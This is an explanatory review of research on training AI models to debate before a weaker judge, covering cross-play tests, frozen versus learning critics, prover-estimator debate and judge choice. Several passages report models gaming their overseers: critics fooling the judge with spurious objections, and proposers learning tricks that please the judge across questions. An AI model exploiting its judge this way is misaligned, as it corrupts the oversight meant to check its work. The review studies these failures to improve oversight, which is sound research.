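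The instructions given to the models mattered less than their rewards. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to attack as persistently as the others. Proposers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the rest. These similar results despite the different prompts are some evidence that the rewards determined the outcome. But a prompt is easy to unlearn, and Kenton and colleagues did not test models with deceptive habits from earlier training.

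They also used the true answers to train a critic against solutions from a frozen model. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This suggests that both the judge and the critic's ability limit what debate can achieve.

### What the cross-play test measures

A stable win rate in self-play can't show that learning has stopped, because both sides may be improving or changing at the same pace. For a run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues therefore paired each saved version of the proposer with the critic from the same point in training and with critics saved 5% of training earlier and later.

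Later proposers did better than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics did better than earlier ones against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. Accuracy on new problems also levelled off around 40% of the way through training.

In the three-by-two debate, a simple cycle would look different. Suppose the critic attacks quotes and the proposer switches from fabricating a quote to making a logical error. Against that critic, the proposer's win rate rises from 20% to 90%. The critic then switches to attacking logic and gains just as much against that proposer. Each side's later versions would keep beating the other side's earlier versions while the cycle lasted, though neither side made lasting progress. Kenton and colleagues saw no such pattern late in training.

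The test could still miss some cycles. If a full cycle took most of the training run, two versions 5% apart would differ only slightly, and noise could hide the difference. Matches between distant versions would be a better check, for example to see whether the final critic can still catch early proposers' errors.

Cross-play also doesn't measure exploitability, because every opponent comes from the same training run. If no critic in the run could attack logic, as in the earlier example of size-limited critics, a proposer that always made a logical error would look perfectly stable, even though its exploitability is 0.4.

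The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the two roles stopped making clear gains against neighbouring versions, in a game with a short word limit for critics, one particular judge and a single network playing both roles. Training new critics against the frozen final proposer, under the same word limit and judge, would be a stronger test.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

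Kenton and colleagues compare their study with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse during training.

The proposer can keep learning from an unreliable judge as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. Suppose spurious attacks cut the success rate of correct solutions from 90% to 20%, and that of wrong solutions from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but being correct still raises the proposer's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. If the critic became so persuasive that every solution lost, this incentive would disappear. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

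Kenton and colleagues think the starting point explains much of the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems in their easier dataset, and a judge that was already accurate on them, so they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which the model still had to learn both to solve and to criticise, and they adjusted all of its weights. The word limit is another difference that could matter, given what happened without it. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which matter most.

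### Does the critic have to learn?

A critic that never changes takes much less compute than one that trains alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary experiments and found them no better than having no critic, though they give no figures. For the proposer, a frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to a more complicated frozen judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws.

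The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 questions, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then scored every combination. This gave the group a small game whose payoffs it could write down in full.

The researchers simulated training with best-of-N selection. A best-of-ten critic draws ten critiques at random, with repeats allowed, and uses the one that the judge finds most damaging. The researchers scored each solution by how well it did against this critic, then used the same method to select the proposer's solutions. Applying selection to the proposer alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic without selection prevented this drop in accuracy. Selecting the critic's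 best attacks as well made almost no difference to average accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

Even in this small game, a best-of-ten critic is still far from a best response, because it uses the most damaging of the 50 critiques only about 18% of the time. Arcadia Alignment's estimates also become noisier as selection gets stronger, because they depend on fewer samples. The researchers call their results on optimising the critic inconclusive.

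| | DeepMind's training runs | Arcadia Alignment's selection |
|---|---|---|
| How players improve | Reinforcement learning over a full run | Choosing among sampled texts |
| Tasks | Competition-style maths | Programming, formal proofs, grid puzzles |
| Judge | Reasons before voting, eight votes | Gives a one-word verdict |
| Tricks learned on one question help on others | Yes | No |
| Effect of a fixed critic | No better than no critic | Usually improves accuracy |

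The result in the fourth row may explain the one in the last row. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the model's mathematical skill carried over much less well to new problems, but its ability to please the judge carried over almost as well as before. A trick that pleases the judge on one question often works on many. A proposer that trains for long enough can learn what a fixed critic always misses and exploit it across questions, whereas best-of-N selection starts afresh on each question. A fixed critic could therefore be enough for light optimisation but fail under heavy training.

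The judge's reasoning probably explains less, because Arcadia Alignment repeated the programming test with a judge that reasoned before answering and reached the same conclusions about the critic.

The critic's ability also matters. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the best critiques contained a working counterexample, which convinced the judge. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and selection lowered accuracy. More practice at persuading the judge doesn't make up for failing to find the error. Elasky and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

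In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's score over extra critiques helped a great deal, while using them to find the most damaging attack helped little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of a critic in this setting may therefore come from a steadier score, which doesn't require an adaptive opponent. One way to settle the disagreement would be to train the same proposer on the same problems, once against a frozen critic and once against a learning one, until at least one run stopped improving.

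### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The prover broke a claim about a QuALITY passage into sub-claims, and the estimator gave each a probability. Larger models stood in for the human who checks the final sub-claim. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round to imitate a Stackelberg game.

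The estimator did not reliably improve at predicting which sub-claims were true. Its accuracy hovered around 60%, and in a sample debate its estimates stayed near 50% at every level. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into "non-informative equilibria".

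The measurements don't establish that the players were at an equilibrium. The relative entropy between the trained prover and the original model stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed, and a player that hasn't learned anything will look stable whether or not it has a better strategy.

The experiment's small scale makes a training failure likely. Most of the work used a 1-billion-parameter model and at most 100 rounds, or about 20 updates for the prover. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and did not test the protocol on deliberately hidden flaws, the problem it is meant to solve.

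The game also differed from the one in the theorem because Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on how close its probabilities were to the larger models' verdicts. In the original protocol, the estimator's incentive comes from its contest with the prover. They argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list model size and compute among the likely causes. Their study shows that a small model doesn't easily learn the protocol from these rewards, but it doesn't show whether a larger one would reach an honest equilibrium.

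### Would the results hold with another judge?

Kenton and colleagues found that a judge was easier to hack with its reasoning turned off. But turning off reasoning both makes the judge worse at judging and widens the gap between it and the debaters, so their test can't separate the two effects. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies this question for training without a critic. Its main experiments use judges between 1 and 16 times the size of the model being trained. In its logs, judges accept more answers while true accuracy stays flat, so a larger judge doesn't guarantee protection. It has no clean test of a judge weaker than the model being trained, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

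Human judges may respond to debates differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, without training them to debate. People's accuracy rose from 41% before reading a debate to 58% afterwards, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

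Each judge therefore defines its own game, even when the debaters and questions are the same. A proposer could be close to equilibrium with the judge it trained on and do badly with another. Adding votes helps only to a limited extent. Carro and colleagues found that none of their methods for combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy. The eight votes in DeepMind's study all come from one model, so averaging them reduces random errors but not the errors the model makes every time.

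Arnesen and colleagues checked whether their debaters' skill carried over to a second judge. Across saved versions of the debater, win rates under the judge used in training had a 0.98 correlation with win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. For models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. Debate training seems to have taught arguments that were less specific to one judge. However, both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that a human judge would not have.
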